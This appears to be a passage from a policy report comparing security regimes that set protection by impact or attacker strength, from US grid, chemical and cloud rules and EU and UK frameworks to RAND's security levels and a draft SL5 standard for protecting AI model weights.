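These remained estimates because FERC approved version 5 in 2013 and let utilities move to it without ever applying version 4. They also obscure some losses. The criteria would have selected more of the largest power plants but fewer small ones, and would have excluded some facilities that utilities had themselves judged critical. FERC asked whether utilities could still add essential facilities that met none of the criteria.

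Two utilities opposed the change. Hydro-Québec argued that voltage and megawatts do not measure how much the grid depends on a facility, and wanted to let utilities keep using their own risk assessments alongside the criteria. NV Energy said that the 500 kV test would include some of its lines at the edge of the network, where a failure would not threaten the wider system. FERC accepted that the thresholds mostly measure size. It approved them because NERC had explained where the values came from and because the law gives weight to NERC's technical expertise. FERC was more worried that version 4 would protect too little.

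The utilities are right that a size test will include some large facilities that matter little and leave out some small ones that matter a lot. But utilities had been free for several years to judge for themselves which facilities were important, with poor results, and an inspector can check a voltage far more easily than a company's own assessment of risk.

Utilities also have to face consequences when checks find errors. Under NERC's draft penalty scale, a utility that failed to draw up a list of critical facilities would commit a severe violation, but the scale had no entry for leaving a critical facility off the list, so FERC proposed adding one.

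FERC was also concerned that an adversary could use the published criteria to work out which types of facility fall below them and so have no mandatory protection. This danger came partly from the all-or-nothing design of version 4, and FERC urged NERC to move quickly to a version with several tiers.

### High, medium and low impact

Version 5 gives every relevant computer system on the bulk grid at least some protection. NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022), written by a team of industry experts, describes how this expanded the standards from a fairly small number of critical computers to millions of devices. To keep the work manageable, NERC borrowed the idea of graduated impact levels from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency whose security guidance federal bodies follow.

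| Impact category | Typical systems | How the utility protects them |
|---|---|---|
| High | Those in control centres that run a large part of the grid | System by system, and for some duties device by device |
| Medium | Those that could cut off 1,500 MW at one plant; those controlling 500 kV lines or major hubs; those in smaller control centres | System by system, and for some duties device by device |
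| Low | All others | Site by site, under a basic security plan |

The category applies to each computer system, not to the whole site. Within one substation, a device that protects a 500 kV line is medium impact, while a device that protects a 100 kV line is low impact. Similarly, a system that controls a single 20 MW generator is low impact even at a very large power plant.

A utility cannot lower a system's category by citing a backup. NERC's *Technical Rationale Project 2021-03 CIP-002*, a guide to proposed revisions, explains that redundancy does not fix a security weakness, presumably because an attacker who can break into one system can often break into the backup too.

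The plan for low-impact systems must cover five subjects: staff awareness, physical access, electronic access, incident response, and laptops or memory sticks that people carry in. The utility does not have to list each device. NERC argues that dealing with millions of minor devices one by one would take staff and money away from the important systems.

People still have to interpret bright-line rules. NERC found in a field test that many owners of transmission lines struggled with the definition of a control centre. In April 2024, its drafters proposed a new definition and a points system for deciding which centres are medium impact. Each line that a centre controls would score 250, 700 or 1,300 points depending on its voltage, and a centre would need more than 6,000 points to be medium impact. In one of the drafters' examples, a centre with five lines of 200 to 299 kV and two of 300 to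 499 kV scores 5 × 700 + 2 × 1,300 = 6,100, so it is medium impact. With one fewer of the smaller lines, it would score 5,400 and be low impact.

The proposal also lets centres that score under 12,000 leave one group of lines out of the score if the group mainly serves local customers and exports no more than 75 MW outside emergencies. In another example, a centre uses this exception to reduce its score from 9,400 to 5,900. The exception makes the test more accurate, but it adds a calculation that the utility must perform and the auditor must check.

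Many plant owners responded to the 1,500 MW threshold by separating the control networks within their plants. NERC gives the example of a plant with two 800 MW units on one control network. A single fault or intrusion could stop both units, losing 1,600 MW, so the shared system is medium impact. If the owner splits the network in two, each new network controls only 800 MW and both are low impact. NERC counts this as a success, since an intruder who gets into one network can no longer stop the whole plant. The split also frees the owner from the full set of standards. The overall gain in grid security depends on whether the two new systems are really independent.

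### Why the threshold missed coordinated attacks

The 1,500 MW threshold comes from a reserve meant to cover one large failure. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019), a review of the grid's cybersecurity for Congress, found that NERC had chosen the threshold by considering the loss of one large facility, and had assumed that a neighbouring region could supply part of the missing power. NERC's analysis did not cover an attack on several places at once. When GAO asked FERC's staff for any other analysis behind the threshold, they could not provide it.

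Five power plants of 1,400 MW each would all be below the line, so unless some other criterion applied, their control systems would be low impact and need only the basic plan. An attacker who shut down all five would cut 7,000 MW from the grid, more than four and a half times the amount that NERC considered serious enough to justify full protection at a single plant.

Whether that would cause a blackout depends on where the plants are. If they were in five different areas, each area's reserve might cover its own loss. But the threshold was based on areas getting help from their neighbours, which in this case would also be short of power. GAO also noted that repairs could be harder than after a local disaster, because the damage would be spread over several regions.

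NERC's standards let a grid planner or coordinator designate a smaller plant as medium impact if they think it is important. But FERC officials told GAO that they keep no record of these designations apart from what they see in individual audits, so they could not say how far the designations filled the gap.

NERC's main reply was that it encourages owners to divide their control systems so that each handles less than 1,500 MW. An attacker then has to break into more systems to cause the same loss. GAO answered that breaking into more systems may not be much harder if they share a weakness. It added that smaller systems are likely to have weaker protection because the full standards do not apply to them.

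Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 20% chance of shutting down each of the five plants. If the plants use different equipment and the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of losing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they all run the same faulty software, so that an attack works on either all five or none, the chance is 20%. The average loss is 1,400 MW in both cases, but losing all 7,000 MW is over 600 times more likely in the second. Dividing a control system helps only to the extent that its parts do not fail for the same reason, which a megawatt threshold does not measure.

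FERC officials said they had thought about coordinated attacks when they approved the threshold but had not evaluated them, because they lacked the information to construct a credible threat scenario. An impact category is meant to let the regulator avoid describing an attacker, but NERC could estimate the impact only by assuming something about the cause, and it assumed a single event. That assumption suits equipment failures but is much too mild for the kind of attacker Assante had described ten years earlier.

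The likelihood of such an attack is uncertain. At the time of the review, cyberattacks had disrupted power in other countries but had reportedly never caused an outage in the United States. Federal studies indicated that cyberattacks could cause widespread outages, but the studies disagreed with one another or had serious limitations. One Department of Energy assessment modeled only part of the grid as it was around 1980. GAO recommended that FERC evaluate the risk of a coordinated attack and then decide whether to change the threshold. FERC agreed to take steps to do so, while NERC saw no need to change the threshold yet.

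### Strengthening the lowest category

The issue became more urgent in December 2020, when the security company FireEye revealed a supply-chain attack through Orion, a widely used network management product made by SolarWinds. Such products have broad access to the networks they manage, so one compromised supplier could give an attacker a way into many utilities. In February 2021, NERC's board withdrew a planned revision of the criteria for control centres and ordered a review of the whole low-impact category.

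In findings published in October 2022, the team concluded that low-impact systems are "truly low impact" individually and recommended leaving the criteria unchanged. Most low-impact power plants have a capacity below 500 MW, and the grid regularly keeps running after losing a single plant or line. But the team accepted that an attacker who controlled many of these systems together could have a medium or high impact, possibly across a whole interconnection (one of the three large grids that serve the contiguous United States).

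To decide what to add, the team ranked methods of coordinated attack by how easy they were, how much they could disrupt and how probable they seemed. Unauthorised remote access and malicious software ranked highest. Compromised suppliers and a single person with inside access were in the middle, and simultaneous break-ins by several people at different sites were near the bottom. The team then compared each method with the existing duties and found that utilities did not have to authenticate people who connected remotely to low-impact sites, so an intruder might move easily from one site to the next.

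FERC continued to treat the categories differently. FERC (2023) called for monitoring inside utilities' networks for all high-impact systems and for medium-impact systems with outside connections. For the rest, it asked NERC for a study within 12 months. It also approved a separate standard that lets utilities detect and cut off suspicious connections from vendors to low-impact sites. In FERC's news release, Chairman Phillips said that the vast majority of the grid's assets were low impact and that their number would grow.

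The main repair came with Order No. 918, which FERC issued on 19 March 2026. In it, FERC (2026) approved a new version of the standard for low-impact systems, CIP-003-11, with three additional controls for sites that outsiders can reach over a network:

- Utilities must authenticate remote users before letting them in.
- They must protect passwords and other authentication information while it travels over the network.
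- They must detect malicious communications to or between these sites, whoever sends them. The earlier standard required this only for connections from vendors.

All 1,673 US entities subject to the CIP standards have to conform. FERC estimated the paperwork at 154 hours, or $14,938, per entity over three years, about $25 million in total. It classed 406 entities as small and expected each of them to spend about $19,000 more to implement the controls, for a total of $33,938. FERC did not consider this a significant burden. The cost is small compared with what nuclear plants spent on security after 2001, although that spending also covered guards and barriers.

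NERC and the utilities' trade associations supported the standard. Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC that it was incomplete. Haddad mainly objected that the standard would require utilities to detect intruders but not to do enough about them. He cited Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that the US government attributes to the Chinese state, and the attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline as evidence that intruders can persist and spread if nobody responds. He wanted FERC to send the standard back to NERC and add duties to respond, shared security centres and support for small utilities. Ravnitzky worried about intruders who enter through a weak site and move to an important one. He asked for response deadlines, divisions between networks and minimum encryption standards.

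FERC conceded that the standard contains no explicit duty to respond or make repairs unless the grid is disrupted. It declined to add one because utilities must already have plans for responding to incidents at low-impact sites, and NERC intends to write guidance on improving such plans. FERC also expected the new controls to make it harder for intruders to move between systems. It rejected Haddad's idea of a federal task force for small utilities as outside the scope of the proceeding.

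The first answer is not very reassuring. Under a plan, staff must respond in some way once they recognise an incident, but guidance is voluntary, and a small utility with nobody on duty overnight might take days to detect an intrusion and act on it. FERC's second expectation is more plausible for intruders who rely on stolen or missing credentials than for those who compromise a trusted supplier. NERC had noted in its review that single passwords are easy to steal, but it recommended authentication without specifying a second factor, such as a code from a separate device.

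FERC had also asked whether it should order NERC to study how threats to low-impact systems had changed since 2022. Ravnitzky wanted a public paper that traced plausible attacks from a minor site to their effects on the grid, with measures of how well utilities detect and respond to them. Haddad warned that threat assessments quickly become outdated and called for regular reviews. NERC and the trade associations replied that a study would duplicate work already in progress, including a broad plan for future standards called the CIP Roadmap.

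FERC refused to order the study. It was satisfied that the Roadmap, which NERC had published in January 2026, covered the relevant dangers, such as remote access by third parties, shared cloud services and movement between systems. FERC expects NERC to report any important findings. However, the Roadmap does not set a fixed deadline for each recommendation, so NERC will schedule the work itself instead of having to deliver a report by a set date.

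Under the new standard, the five 1,400 MW plants are still low impact, so their owners do not have to meet the full standards. They will have more secure remote connections and a better chance of noticing an intruder, which makes a coordinated attack harder. But FERC has not specified what kind of attacker the new controls should be able to stop.

### Physical attacks on substations

The physical security standard, CIP-014, combines impact with an assessment of attackers. NERC wrote it at FERC's direction after gunmen damaged the Metcalf substation in California in 2013. The standard first selects large substations by their voltage and connections. The owner then studies which of these, if disabled, could cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures across an interconnection, and an independent party must verify the result. A large substation can therefore be excluded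 if the grid would survive without it, which addresses the kind of complaint that NV Energy made about the cybersecurity criteria.

For each remaining substation, the owner assesses the threats it faces and its weak points. The assessment must consider the site's particular features, past attacks on similar facilities and any warnings from intelligence or law enforcement agencies. The owner then writes a security plan, and another outside reviewer examines both.

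Under CIP-014, unlike in nuclear regulation, each owner decides for itself what kind of attacker to plan for. This lets an owner in a remote area prepare for different dangers from one in a city, but it also gives owners back some of the discretion that utilities used poorly under the first cybersecurity standards. Two owners of similar substations could plan for attackers of very different strength and both comply. Outside reviewers limit this risk, but they have no common adversary profile to compare the plans with. NERC's information-sharing centre offers utilities a design basis threat for the electricity sector, but using it is voluntary.

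Some critics think the standard's scope is also too narrow. The Secure the Grid Coalition's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2023) asked FERC to widen the criteria for choosing sites and to give NERC no more than 90 days to submit a new standard. The coalition feared that coordinated physical attacks would cause long, widespread blackouts. Owners generally study the loss of one substation at a time under CIP-014, so the standard may leave out substations that the grid could lose individually but not together.

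## How have chemical, cloud and European rules combined attackers and impact?

Several security regimes fall between the nuclear and grid models. They rank sites or systems by potential harm, but they also include assumptions about the attacker, either in the ranking, in the protection required at each rank or in a later test. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), the US programme for chemical plants, worked this way from 2007 until its legal authority expired in 2023.

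### From a list of chemicals to four tiers

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a list of 322 "chemicals of interest", with a threshold quantity for each. A site that reached a threshold had 60 days to complete an online survey, the Top-Screen, about its location and what it stored. The threshold was 10,000 pounds for butane, which is flammable, but only 15 pounds for oxygen difluoride, which a thief could use as a weapon. DHS also specified how an attacker might misuse each chemical, and sometimes set different thresholds for different kinds of misuse.

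The list was a bright-line criterion, but reaching a threshold led only to screening. DHS then estimated each site's risk and decided whether the rest of the programme applied. By January 2013, according to GAO, DHS had reviewed about 40,000 facilities and designated about 4,400 as high risk. Of the 3,495 that had received a final tier, 117 were in tier 1, the highest-risk tier, and 1,932 were in tier 4. A university laboratory or food factory might therefore only have to fill in a survey. Unlike the first grid standards, CFATS did not let companies decide whether they were important, although DHS relied on data they supplied.

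DHS used three models to score the sites. In the first, a terrorist releases the chemical on site, and the model estimates the harm to people nearby. In the second, the terrorist steals the chemical and uses it wherever it would do the most harm. In the third, the terrorist takes it and mixes it with water to create a toxic release in a medium-sized city. About 90% of the sites with a final tier received it because of the theft scenario.

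Each high-risk site then had to meet 18 performance standards on subjects such as perimeter security, access control, background checks and cybersecurity. The site proposed its own measures in a security plan suited to its tier, and DHS inspected the site before approving the plan. From 2015, sites in the two lower tiers could instead adopt measures that DHS had specified, which was faster but less flexible. CFATS had no equivalent of the nuclear design basis threat. Each site had to describe the threats it faced from outsiders, insiders and outsiders with inside help.

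### What reviewers found wrong with the tiers

DHS intended its risk score for chemical sites to combine threat, vulnerability and consequence. In 2013, GAO found that the score mostly measured casualties. It left out economic damage because DHS had not collected enough data. It also left out threat for the 90% of sites that were placed in a risk tier because of theft, and used five-year-old threat figures for the rest. Officials argued that they could not predict where a thief would use a stolen chemical. GAO pointed out that the sabotage model also assumed an unknown location but still included threat.

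DHS left vulnerability out of the score. It asked sites about their guards and alarms but did not use the answers, because it had not checked them and owners tended to overstate or understate their weaknesses. Two plants with the same chemicals and surroundings would get the same score even if only one had a fence.

This last omission may be less serious than it sounds. If good security lowered a plant's tier, the plant could qualify for lighter duties and then remove that security. DHS introduced a new method in 2016 that largely avoids the problem. *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, a fact sheet from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that later ran the programme, lists features such as underground storage and containers too large to carry off easily. An owner is unlikely to remove these after receiving a lower tier. But much of the method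 is sensitive or classified, so an owner could not work out a plant's tier in advance the way a utility can by checking a line's voltage.

Incorrect data had also put about 250 sites in too high a tier, and about 100 of them left the programme after DHS corrected the data. In 2015, GAO estimated from a sample that more than 2,700 sites had made errors in reporting how far a harmful toxic cloud could spread. DHS responded by doing this calculation itself and checking most surveys by hand.

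GAO reported that by February 2018, DHS had used the new method to assess 29,195 sites and found 3,500 to be high risk. These included 889 that the old method had left out, while another 430 lost their high-risk status. Of the roughly 2,800 sites that already had a tier, only about 1,000 kept the same one. Some had changed what they stored, but DHS attributed much of the movement to better estimates of harm. Hundreds of plants may therefore have gone without required protection for years because of how DHS calculated a score. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Security* also lists the inclusion or exclusion of sites as a regulatory effect of the tiering method.

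Evidence that the programme made plants safer is limited. In 2013, GAO estimated that DHS would need seven to nine years to review its backlog of security plans, although DHS later cleared most of it. DHS carried out 3,553 compliance inspections between the 2014 fiscal year and May 2018, but ordered corrective action after only two. In one case, inspectors could not find a fence and gate alarm that the plant had described in its plan. Officials credited the low number to their practice of helping sites comply, which may be right, but DHS did not measure how much the inspected measures reduced vulnerability. DHS also did not update the programme's cybersecurity guidance for ten years, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Needs To Review Cyber Security Guidance For Chemical Facilities, GAO Says*.

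### What the 2023 lapse left behind

The House voted 409–1 to renew CFATS in July 2023, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023) reports that Paul argued every company already has an incentive to protect hazardous chemicals. He offered to let the bill through if it included an amendment against duplicate federal programmes. Axios expected Congress to renew the programme that September, but Congress did not.

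About 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities were high risk when the programme ended, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026). CISA can no longer inspect them, order repairs or make their owners report their chemicals. Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* notes that owners may drop security measures they consider unnecessary or too expensive, unless another federal rule applies. Nobody seems to know how many have done so. CISA has not assessed the effects of the lapse and no longer keeps its old inspection data in a form GAO could review.

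The companies and officials GAO interviewed most regretted losing the checks of staff against the government's terrorist watchlist. CISA had been continuously vetting about 500,000 people for roughly $500,000 a year. It estimated that in the first four months after the lapse, sites had to decide on access for about 36,000 people without these checks. The checks had found more than ten people with possible terrorist ties over the programme's lifetime, and CISA concluded that it would probably have found another in those four months. That looks too confident, since ten people in about eight years is roughly one every ten months. The loss still weakens Paul's argument, because a company can pay for its own fence but has no access to the watchlist. GAO recommended that CISA offer voluntary vetting, but DHS did not agree. CISA's active chemical security staff also fell from 214 to 52 between the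 2024 and 2025 fiscal years.

The CFATS list of chemicals may also be used in rules on drone flights. In May 2026, the FAA (2026), the US aviation regulator, proposed letting operators of certain sites request limits on drone flights nearby. An applicant would first show that its site is of an eligible type and then demonstrate a need for the restriction. According to the American Chemistry Council's *ACC Comments to FAA Over Proposed Rule to Implement Section 2209*, the chemical criteria come from the CFATS list. The council, an industry group, wants the FAA to also accept other thresholds that a site can justify technically.

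### Impact levels for cloud services

American agencies rate their information systems under FIPS 199, a federal standard that NIST published in 2004. They rate the potential impact of three kinds of failure: someone reads information they should not see, someone alters it, or the system becomes unavailable. The impact is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. A companion standard, FIPS 200, gives the whole system the highest of the three ratings. For example, a service that publishes flood warnings would rate low for disclosure, because secrecy hardly matters, and moderate for alteration, because a false warning might do serious harm. The service would still be high impact overall, because an outage during a flood could cost lives.

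FedRAMP sets security controls for each level, and its 2023 lists contain 156 for low-impact services, 323 for moderate and 410 for high. An independent assessor checks the provider's controls, and the provider must keep monitoring its service afterwards. FedRAMP thus specifies many of the measures itself, whereas CFATS specified the results and let each site propose how to achieve them. Mitch and colleagues sketch a three-tier extension of FedRAMP for AI developers that sell to federal agencies.

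Even the controls for high-impact services may not stop a very capable attacker. NIST designed its standard control lists, on which FedRAMP builds, as a general starting point, and says they do not specifically address insiders or "advanced persistent threats". An advanced persistent threat is an attacker with great expertise and resources who keeps pursuing the same target, typically a state intelligence service. FedRAMP narrowed this gap in 2023 by scoring controls against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques seen in real attacks. The catalogue helps with choosing controls, but it does not establish how much skill or money an attacker would need to defeat them.

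NIST dealt with advanced attackers in a separate publication, SP 800-172, in 2021. It contains 35 enhanced requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified federal information, such as having two people approve critical operations and searching networks for intruders who have escaped detection. NIST assumes that an advanced attacker may get in anyway, so many of the requirements aim to limit the damage. The requirements apply only if an agency writes them into a contract, usually for a critical programme or a particularly valuable system. The Defense Department chose 24 of them for the top level of its contractor certification scheme and expected about 1% of its contractors to need that level. SP 800-172 therefore combines impact and attackers, since it covers contractors based on the importance of their information and sets the additional protection to counter a class of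 attacker.

### Levels that name the attacker

IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems, includes the attacker in the definition of each security level. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse. Level 2 protects against deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources and general skills. Level 3 protects against attackers who use sophisticated means and know industrial systems, and level 4 against those who also have extensive resources and strong motivation. These levels are separate from RAND's five security levels for model weights, although both are abbreviated SL.

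A plant's owner divides its systems into zones and sets a target level for each after considering what could go wrong there and how much harm it would cause. Each higher level assumes a stronger attacker and sets stricter requirements. For people logging in, level 1 requires some form of identification and level 2 requires each person to have a unique identity. Level 3 adds a second proof of identity for connections from untrusted networks, and level 4 requires it on every network.

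The standards distinguish the level a product can support from the level a plant achieves once the product is installed and configured. This distinction is useful because an operator can buy level 3 equipment and leave the second login step switched off. But terms such as "moderate resources" are too vague for a tester to know how many people or weeks to allow. Having every feature on the level 3 list does not prove that a product can resist a level 3 attacker.

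The European Union's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 ties testing more closely to the type of attacker. It creates a framework for certifying digital products, services and processes at three assurance levels. The level should reflect the probability and impact of an incident in the intended use. "Basic" covers known basic risks, and a certification scheme may let manufacturers assess themselves. "Substantial" covers attackers with limited skills and resources. "High" covers state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources, and requires penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in.

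The first scheme under the act, adopted in 2024, uses an older international method, the Common Criteria, to measure how difficult an attack is. Evaluators assign points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, product access and equipment an attack requires. Suppose an expert (6 points) could exploit a flaw in a month (4) with public information (0), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4), for a total of 15. Under the general scoring table, a product must resist attacks worth up to 13 points at the third level of vulnerability testing and up to 19 at the fourth. The flaw would be acceptable at the third level but not the fourth, yet the EU scheme labels both "high". A buyer worried about capable attackers would therefore need to read the certificate as well as the label. Certification is voluntary unless another law requires it, so the act itself makes it mandatory for few systems.

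In the United Kingdom, the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework describes about 40 security outcomes for organisations that provide essential services. A profile specifies how fully an organisation should achieve each one. The basic profile is meant to protect against common attacks that use widely available tools, and the enhanced profile against more capable attackers who pursue a particular target. Regulators decide which profile to expect in their sectors, and government departments use a similar pair for their own critical systems. The National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that independent assessors had examined 58 of these systems and found significant gaps. Their findings show why outside checks are useful, although an assessment against outcomes is mostly a review of evidence and does not include a simulated attack.

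### Selecting financial firms and then attacking them

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, includes such attacks. All covered financial firms must manage their technology risks, but only some must undergo "threat-led penetration testing", normally at least every three years. Authorities select these firms by their importance to the financial system, their potential effect on its stability and their technology risks. Typical candidates are systemically important banks and the central institutions that settle securities trades. An authority can exempt a firm that meets the size criteria if its risks do not justify a test.

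An outside intelligence provider then studies who might attack the firm and how. The firm chooses at least three attack scenarios, and the authority must approve the test plan. Testers attack the firm's live systems for at least twelve weeks without warning the staff who defend them. Afterwards, the testers and defenders review the attack, and the firm plans its repairs.

Attackers in these tests have far more time than in the three-day exercises at American nuclear plants, and they use methods that real criminals or states might use against the particular firm. However, two similar banks may face tests of different difficulty. DORA also sets no pass mark. The authority certifies that the firm carried out the test properly, whether or not the defenders won. DORA thus uses the adversary profile to find weaknesses, whereas in nuclear regulation the profile is also the standard the plant must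 meet.

### Writing one's own threat profile

The Department of Energy prescribes an attacker for its nuclear weapons sites but advises energy companies to write their own profiles. Its *Cybersecurity Threat Profile Development Guide*, issued in July 2026, defines a threat profile as a collection of scenarios of significant concern to the organisation. The company first lists its important functions and the ways an attack could harm them. It then identifies the attacks that could cause that harm, ranks them and describes the most important in more detail. A description may include the attacker's identity, motives and methods, and the weaknesses and defences involved.

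The guide gives five types of attacker as examples: state-sponsored groups, cybercrime gangs, hacktivists, attention-seekers and insiders. A basic profile can stop at these types. A company that wants to name particular groups should start with five to ten and ask whether the information would change any decision. In one worked example, a maintenance contractor plugs an infected storage device into the electricity network of a fictional utility with about 500,000 customers and unknowingly spreads ransomware. A national profile focused on skilled outsiders might overlook this contractor, but a company that knows who services its equipment can plan for the problem. Larger companies may need several profiles, such as one for gas production and another for pipelines.

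If regulators enforced profiles that companies write themselves, a company could leave out the attackers that would be most expensive to stop, much as many utilities identified few critical assets when they could choose their own. The department avoids this problem by stating that the guide is not for regulatory use. A company gains little from understating its threats when no duty depends on the profile. It may still give less weight to harm outside its own business, although the department instructs it to consider loss of life and damage to others.

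The table compares the schemes.

| Scheme | Who is covered | What attacker is assumed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFATS, until 2023 | Sites with listed chemicals and a high risk score | Terrorists who release, steal or sabotage chemicals, with no set strength | DHS set the tier and approved the site's plan |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services used by federal agencies | No specified attacker; separate NIST requirements address advanced ones | Agencies rate the impact; FedRAMP sets the controls |
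| IEC 62443 | Industrial control systems whose owners adopt it, or must | Four levels, from accidental misuse to well-resourced experts | Usually the plant's owner |
| EU Cybersecurity Act | Products, services and processes submitted for certification | Limited skills at "substantial", significant skills at "high" | The scheme defines the levels; the applicant usually picks one |
| UK Cyber Assessment Framework | Essential services and critical government systems | Common attacks for the basic profile, capable targeted ones for the enhanced | The regulator or central government |
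| DORA testing | Financial firms selected for their importance and risk | Realistic attackers chosen for each firm | The authority picks the firms and approves the test plan |
| Department of Energy guide | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Whatever the organisation considers most important | The organisation |

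## How can AI security be set by the attacker it must withstand?

In 2024, RAND's report on securing model weights gave AI developers adversary profiles to plan against. Several developers had already promised to tighten security as their models became more dangerous, but RAND noted that their policies did not yet contain concrete plans for doing so. General guidance such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework did not fill this gap because it lets each organisation define its own requirements, so two companies facing the same spies can end up with very different defences. RAND considered this reasonable when a company risks only its own money, but a problem when a theft could harm society, so it defined five classes of attack and a level of security to stop each.

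### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes "operational capacities" and numbers them OC1 to OC5. The table gives the approximate upper limit of each class, as reprinted in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop OC1 attacks, SL2 OC2 attacks, and so on.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Typical attackers |
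|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure or, for insiders, access to the company's systems | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
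| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

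The classes describe operations, so the same state can appear in both of the last two rows. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. A developer choosing between SL4 and SL5 therefore has to judge whether a state wants its model and how badly. The budget for an operation rises tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5.

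The budgets can be misleading because they cover only the operation itself. A state that has already found a flaw in widely used software can exploit it again at little extra cost. RAND warns that estimating a system's security from the full cost of an attack can therefore make it look safer from states than it is.

OC3 covers both criminal syndicates and insiders. An insider has less money and skill than a syndicate but starts with access to the company's systems. RAND put them in one class because defending against either costs about the same, and SL3 includes the measures against both. A developer that could stop a syndicate but not a disgruntled researcher would not meet SL3.

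The definitions of the levels leave room for interpretation. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacks corresponding to their level, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the attacks corresponding to its level. RAND gives no probability for "likely", which matters if attackers try repeatedly. If a defence stops 95% of OC4 operations and a state makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

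### From attack routes to defences

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It then compiled its list of 38 ways to steal model weights. RAND included an attack if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

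The experts scored how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the target was an average technology company. RAND generally assigned a countermeasure to the lowest level at which the attack scored above 1. For example, if picking up stray electromagnetic signals from a computer scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, shielding against it would first appear in SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks were infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly to add backup defences.

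This is a systematic way to collect expert judgement, but the scores are not measurements. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and RAND describes each score as a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The evidence is therefore weakest for the levels that matter most for national security.

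The levels are cumulative, and the upper ones quickly become demanding:

- **SL3** requires developers to restrict who can reach the weights, provide access only through software that makes copying difficult, and run a programme against insider threats. It also requires two independent layers of security.
- **SL4** requires four layers. Critical protections, such as limits on how fast data can leave, have to be built into hardware. The developer must also vet investors and occasionally test employees' integrity.
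- **SL5** requires eight layers. Except for production use, the weights stay on a completely isolated network, with protection equivalent to that for the most closely held US government secrets.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND report's lead author, Nevo, later proposed a national effort to reach it. SL3 is much closer. In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* set out 262 controls against 31 attacks, designed for developers to introduce in stages over six to 12 months.

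According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), no company met SL3 in July 2025. The assessments reported in December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which suggests some progress, though different assessors may have applied the level differently.

### What a level leaves open

A Security Level specifies an attacker and a goal, but not which models need that protection. RAND states that the levels do not "in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". A developer could apply SL2 to a model that could help with biological weapons and still describe its security accurately.

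The developer also has to specify the asset, because the defences needed against the same attacker depend on what it wants to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's five classes to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, and identified 44 ways to steal them. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but an insight may exist in code, documents and several researchers' heads, and a thief might learn it by overhearing a phone call.

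The main defence for research insights is to divide the work so that few people know everything. At the highest level, developers would have to ban remote work on these insights, restrict researchers' travel and provide living quarters on site. A company might reasonably choose security level 4 (SL4) for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. A rule that requires only "SL4" therefore leaves open whether insights need the same protection as weights.

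### The SL5 standard

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier, published a first draft of a standard for SL5, the highest security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adopts RAND's OC5 attacker, which has 1,000 people and $1 billion. The standard is meant to give developers the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and of switching it on within six months of deciding to. The contributors include security officers from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though they do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

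The group based the deadline on what it expects AI to be able to do by then. The main use case is a company close to fully automating its own AI research. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force's page at the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that on the current path developers will probably reach that point before they reach SL5.

This use case also makes the model easier to isolate. In 2024, RAND assumed that frontier models usually have to be available online, which makes isolation hard. Thiergart and colleagues expect a model that automates research to be more valuable inside the company than to customers, so they can prohibit all connections to outside networks. A developer could not run a public chatbot from such a network, so it would have to keep the model for internal use or accept weaker protection for the copies that serve customers.

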